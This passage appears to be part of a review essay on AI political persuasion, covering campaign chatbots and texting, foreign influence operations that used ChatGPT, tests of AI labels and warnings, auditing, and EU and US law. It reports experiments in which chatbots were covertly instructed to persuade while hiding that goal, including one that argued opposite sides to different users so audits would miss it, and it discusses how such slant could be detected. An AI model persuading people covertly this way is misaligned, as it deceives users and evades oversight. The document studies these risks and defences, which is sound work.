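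Even these figures may be generous, because voters choose whether to reply. Some who do will already support the candidate, and others will want to complain. NPR also interviewed a voter in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day and was "super, super annoyed". If AI makes texting cheaper and campaigns send more texts as a result, voters may reply even less often.

### Why the results can't settle it

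Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, the election results would show it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in important races.

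This is good evidence against an enormous effect, such as a five-point swing to whichever party spent more, but it can't rule out a modest one. Polls miss for many reasons, including who agrees to answer them, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point effect. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. If the advertisements worked early in the campaign, the polls would already have included the change. An AI-generated advertisement may cost less than an ordinary one, but it can't answer a voter's objections either, so it doesn't test the conversations in which AI did so well.

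In the Wisconsin election, the candidate whom the AI assistant supported won easily. The assistant's 10,000 conversations, not all of them persuasive, could hardly explain her margin in a state with millions of voters.

A randomised trial would be more informative, but comparing people who did and didn't receive a text would require survey answers from more than 5 million people in each group to detect a gain of 0.085 percentage points (the 850 votes above). It would be better to randomise only those who reply, as Broockman and Kalla did with voters who answered the door in Miami. Half of the 17,000 would talk to the campaign's chatbot and half to one that discussed something else. If a tenth of each group later answered a survey, chance would typically produce a difference of about 2.4 points, so the trial could just detect an effect of 5 points.

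### Foreign influence operations

Secret government campaigns to sway opinion abroad are a likely place to see what AI can do, because the governments behind them have strong motives to use it and few scruples about doing so. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence operations that used ChatGPT. The first covered five operations, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which runs from posts that stay within one community on one platform to campaigns that provoke a government response or a call for violence. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

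These operators already had little trouble producing plenty of text. AI let them produce more of it in better English, but their accounts still had no followers. *Can AI Change Your View?* described a much more successful use of false accounts, but on a forum where people had asked for arguments.

The record is imperfect evidence of what AI can do, because the models behind those first five operations are now more than two years old and developers report only the operations they catch. An operation that ran a freely available model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records, and a skilled operator may be both more persuasive and harder to catch. In a more recent example from Tadepalli, an advocacy group found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody seems to have measured whether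 they did.

### Weak, or little used?

The sceptics agree that AI persuades people in experiments but disagree about how much this matters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep following little political news, however much of it AI produces. It predicts that AI will matter more by making propaganda and surveillance cheaper for groups with few resources, and by letting governments build their own version of events into the models they control.

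In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI's overall ability to persuade somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional, well below what the expert comparison suggests. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include diplomacy, building relationships and inventing ideologies, and gives more weight to how little visible influence AI has had than to the experiments.

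The broad definition explains much of the disagreement, since nobody has shown that AI can do a diplomat's job. The argument that judges AI's skill by its visible influence is weaker, because it treats access to people as part of skill. A brilliant barrister with no clients wins no cases. But access matters as much as skill for predicting the next election, so the sceptics' argument is sound there. The eight-week trial strengthens their case, because the covert messages had little effect even on people who received them.

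One reply is that campaigns have barely begun to use what AI can do. In a survey by the trade body for American political consultants, 57% of members used AI every day, but most still used it for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research (AAPC, 2026). Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked on only ten campaigns in 2025. Experiments may also underestimate the models. Linch points out that GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones in OpenAI's own tests, while the Zurich researchers' accounts reached about the 98th in live use on Reddit. The two tests differed in several ways, and the Reddit accounts posted only the best of 16 drafts, but a serious persuader would also choose the best draft. Better use of AI would mostly improve acceptance, though, and a campaign that gets replies from 1.7% of voters needs to improve reception.

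Growing reliance on assistants could solve that problem, because the voter starts the conversation. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports that Californians used chatbots in meaningful numbers to research and fill out their ballots. One voter had felt overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor. A voter like this has asked for advice and has few firm views to defend, which makes both steps of persuasion easier.

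Conversations about elections are still a tiny share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. But a chatbot with tens of millions of users could give many recommendations, especially in the last days before a vote.

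Political campaigns, as well as the company that owns the chatbot, could influence those answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports advice from a study that campaigns should state their positions more clearly on their websites, because chatbots draw on those sites. Chatbots also often cited old interviews on YouTube. A campaign that shapes these sources reaches voters without interrupting them, through a chatbot they may regard as neutral. Velez and colleagues did not test this in their trial, but they think it could have a larger effect than their hidden instruction did.

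Small effects matter because they can decide close elections. This is true of every campaign method, including leaflets, so it is not evidence that AI is especially persuasive.

The hardest objection to assess is that the best covert persuasion goes unnoticed, so the lack of known successes doesn't show that there have been none. But the same could be said of any secret influence, and no evidence could count against it, so it should change our views only a little. It is still a good reason to look harder, particularly at private conversations, which outsiders can't see.

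### Labels and warnings

If exposure grows, people will need other defences. The most popular proposal is to tell them when they are dealing with an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 1,601 Americans a written message about one of four policies. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some people saw a label saying an AI had written theirs, others saw one saying a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

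*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested AI labels in conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to GPT-5.6 Terra, which was told to argue for a policy and hide that goal. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent AI label throughout. A third saw the label and, before the conversation, the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

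Orchinik and Rand (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which some participants read a short, general warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may then present information selectively. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead told people that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The table shows how much each approach reduced persuasion.

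| What people saw before the conversation | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|
| An AI label | None detectable |
| An AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 50% |
| A general warning that chatbots can persuade | 46% |
| A message that ChatGPT was biased against their party | 28% |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that their label failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label later remembered one. That can't be the whole explanation, because labels on written messages did tell people something new. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, only 31% of participants who saw no label thought an AI had written the text, yet the label still made no difference. People don't seem to resist an argument just because a machine is making it, but they do treat the machine's purpose as a reason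 to resist.

In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for protected them no better than the general warning alone. A chatbot provider could therefore show everyone the general warning without knowing what each conversation would be about.

People read the warnings immediately before the conversation, so we don't know whether they would still help a month later or after the hundredth viewing. The benefit was modest in absolute terms, about 2 points on a 100-point scale in Orchinik and Rand's first experiment and 3 in their second. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions also relies on its operator to report them truthfully, which a campaign might do but a fraudster would not.

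Some of these defences also make people less likely to accept the truth. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT argued truthfully against economic misconceptions, such as the belief that a government's budget works like a household's. Among people who received the message about bias, 22% reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who didn't. Those who received it also wrote more and argued back harder. Politicians already accuse chatbots of bias, and this result suggests that such accusations could make people harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

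Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging. But they tested it on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Ideally, a warning would make people resist false claims and accept true ones, but nobody has yet shown that a warning can do both.

### Audits

People can't easily detect a chatbot's slant from their own conversations, but outsiders can compare many conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Auditors could send it the same questions every week and look for sudden changes. If a company slanted its chatbot on many issues at once, auditors would have more chances to notice.

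An auditor wouldn't need an enormous number of conversations. If a chatbot brings up a subject in 3.4% of them, as the covert one did, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 conversations is:

1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰ = 97%

One mention proves nothing, because an ordinary chatbot sometimes mentions basic income too. The auditor would have to compare the rate and direction of these mentions with those of earlier versions or rival chatbots.

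A chatbot that adapts to its users would be harder for auditors to catch. In the trial, the chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. An auditor who averaged its answers over all users might have found them fairly balanced. Auditors would need test accounts with different histories and opinions, and would have to compare how the chatbot treated each one. Audits also work only on chatbots that outsiders can reach, so they would do little about a scammer's private messages.

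### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Regulators could more easily show significant harm from a chatbot that tricked people out of their savings than from one that slightly shifted their views on basic income. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Enforcement is behind schedule, as most member states were not on track to appoint their supervisory authorities by the deadline of 2 August 2026.

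Since that date, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that it delayed the transparency rules only briefly, giving providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in machine-readable form. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that the European Commission adopted guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July.

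EU law therefore requires the kind of label that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but it doesn't require the disclosure of purpose that halved persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to identify political advertisements, name the sponsor and explain how they chose their audience. That regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots.

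In the United States, the rules vary by state. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to tell users in certain circumstances that they are not talking to a person, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law prohibits a companion chatbot from recommending a product or a political candidate.

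Campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell voters in the first message that they are texting a virtual assistant, NPR reports, and New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose AI too. The Wisconsin assistant introduced itself as a virtual assistant anyway, and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters".
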